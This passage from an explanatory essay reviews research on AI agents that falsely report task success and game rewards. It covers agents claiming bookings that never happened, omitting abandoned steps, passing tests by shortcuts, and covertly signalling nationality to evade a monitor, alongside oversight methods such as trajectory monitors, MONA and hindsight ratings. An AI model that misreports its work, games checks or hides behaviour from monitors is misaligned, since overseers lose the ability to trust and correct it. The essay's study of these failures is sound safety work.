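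The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another task, a simulated therapy chat, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed.

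These users were language models, and the researchers chose tasks where they expected problems. A real traveller would also eventually discover a missing booking. The experiment still shows that filtering out one form of misleading behaviour can leave the incentive for it in place.

### False reports by recent agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false claims of success in 9,876 customer-service attempts by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Agents claimed success in their closing messages in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where a simulated user could independently check the state of the system. This suggests that such checks discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

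Model judges were poor at spotting these cases. No combination of the five judges and several prompts reached an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Confident wording raised a judge's estimate that the task was complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had completed it. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83. I would hesitate to use it as a reward, though, since an agent could get a better score by changing its wording.

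False reports can be hard to spot because much of their content is true. In a case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove items in Spotify. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after reading a notice that threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and listed only the additions. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted requests before deleting any emails but reported deleting all the eligible ones.

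Researchers disagree about how to interpret this behaviour. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal, which includes an agent claiming that a download succeeded when the tool has reported that the file doesn't exist. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) offers a more innocent explanation. The agents it tested made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed, but they reported the failure honestly when it was explicit in the tool's response. If that finding holds generally, clearer error messages would be a simple remedy.

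Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources of information. The agents typically guessed results, switched sources without saying so or invented files. Changing the prompt to discourage these behaviors brought only limited improvement.

These studies also do not show that training on verdicts caused the behaviour, because they tested models only after training. The best evidence on cause comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave the same tool-using tasks to two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero had gone through much more reinforcement learning and exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often. However, this is only one pair of models, and R1-Zero's rewards came from automatic checks, not from people.

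### Monitoring how the agent succeeds

Even an accurate check of the result can reward an attempt that succeeded by illegitimate means. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes coding agents that passed tests by taking shortcuts instead of solving the problem. The team added a monitor that examined the whole trajectory and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new shortcuts so the team could update the monitor.

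The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored agent, whose pass rate was almost eight points higher. The monitored agent solved far more tasks without a detected shortcut. But the same monitor was used both in training and to measure the outcome, so any shortcut it couldn't detect would count as a clean success.

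Monitoring works best when the rules are clear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming-contest problems, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheating. They expect detection to be harder in large codebases with more complex goals.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent trained against a weak monitor may learn to avoid detection and keep the bad behaviour. It compares this to using weak antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria alive. The booking assistant that switched from lying to discouraging users supports this concern. Qwen's results suggest that developers can stay ahead of the agent for a while if they keep updating the monitor and can still recognise new tricks.

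### Approving steps or rewarding outcomes

Farquhar's group proposes a method that doesn't depend on recognising every trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Their method, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_k + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>k} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_k + a_k$$

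The approval $a_k$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action led to. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In the hotel task, someone would judge the agent's decision at step 3 to drop the filter without asking. They would probably disapprove, and later approval of the confirmation page couldn't reward that decision.

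In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A model judge rewarded correct tests but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set.

In another experiment, an agent had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, writing more negatively about English applicants than about otherwise identical Welsh ones. The monitor didn't detect this. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

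The argument for rewarding outcomes is that users want a suitable room, not eight approved steps. For this reason, the Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers. Cursor likewise argues that real users are harder to fool because they need the work done. Farquhar's group would reply that a user's verdict reflects only what the user can detect, and that a capable agent may learn plans whose harm no user notices.

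A more serious objection is that approval limits agents to plans that people can foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not have learned it. They answer that Go has a perfectly defined winner, whereas when a reward is flawed, a plan that people can't understand may be either brilliant or exploiting the flaw. They also point out that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. An agent could explain its reasoning, and an overseer could consult experts.

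Overseers can also predict badly. Lang and Calandriello's group favoured judging whole conversations because the value of asking the hotel user a question depends on the answer. In a small grid world, Farquhar's group found that even quite inaccurate approval could produce good behaviour if the agent also learned from rewards a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead usually improved performance but eventually brought the reward hacking back. Developers can therefore choose a point between the two methods, but such a simple experiment gives little guidance on where that point should be for a real agent.

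MONA also doesn't stop tricks that take a single step. The misleading report at step 8 is one action, and an overseer who doesn't notice the omission will approve it. The method works only if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect most reward hacking. That advice depends on how capable agents are, so it needs regular review. For an ordinary booking agent, I think the case for approving every step is weak. Approving only a few decisions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, would take much less work and still cover the worst mistakes.

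### Judging after the consequences are known

Developers can wait to ask people whether an action helped, instead of asking them to predict whether it will. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings reward a chatbot for making users too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

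They tested it on a shopping assistant. A language model stood in for the human raters during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and relied on the assistant to learn which products met it. The participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

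| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants equally good until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings, at least when a single fact can show whether the advice was good. The test used only ten shopping scenarios and prepared replies.

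Waiting for real consequences helps less when they are rare. Suppose one hotel guest in ten tries to cancel and discovers the problem, while the others judge as before. Then the miss rate falls only from 70% to 63%. A simulation could show every evaluator a failed cancellation, but only if someone thinks to include one.

Farquhar's group objects that judging by outcomes, even simulated ones, can bring back multi-step tricks. In a version of the loan experiment, they based approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone. Liang and colleagues emphasise that their simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating. This protects against false promises, but not against an agent that achieves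 the measured outcome by unacceptable means, as happened in the loan experiment.

### Inspecting the result

An evaluator can often find a problem today that the user would discover in three weeks. Opening the hotel reservation and reading the cancellation terms takes a minute. If this check caught 95% of hidden problems, an agent that hid one would get an average reward of 0.05, far less than the 0.6 for asking.

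Model judges can do such checks too. For web-page tasks, the Qwen team built a judge that clicks, scrolls and fills in forms on the finished page. When judges saw only code and screenshots, agents learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the pages did better in tests.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes an alternative in which the agent collects screenshots as evidence of its own success. The judge no longer has to review a long trajectory, but the agent can now choose what the judge sees, much as the robot hand did. The hotel agent could present a real screenshot of the confirmation page. It seems safer to let the judge choose what to inspect.

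Inspecting the result still doesn't reveal how the agent reached it. The Qwen agents' shortcuts produced code that really did pass its tests.

### Helping evaluators with critiques

Evaluators can also start from a model's critique of the trajectory, as the data scientists did in the study by Pisupati's group. For the hotel attempt, a useful critique would be "The agent removed the refundable filter at step 3 and did not report it."

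How much this helps depends on whether the critic and the evaluator miss the same things. If the critic flags 60% of the hidden problems that evaluators would otherwise miss, and evaluators confirm every correct flag, the miss rate falls from 70% to 28% and asking becomes better than hiding. If the critic flags only problems that evaluators would have noticed, the miss rate stays at 70%. Even at 28%, hiding a failure earns more reward than admitting it, unless an honest report earns some credit or the penalty for a discovered omission is at least 0.39.

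Critiques matter most when errors are subtle and misleading, but Wen's group notes that researchers have rarely tested such aids on those errors. Evaluators also can't simply accept a critique, since only about half of those Pisupati's group checked were fully correct. And if developers train an agent on verdicts that rely on a critic, the agent can learn to exploit whatever the critic overlooks.
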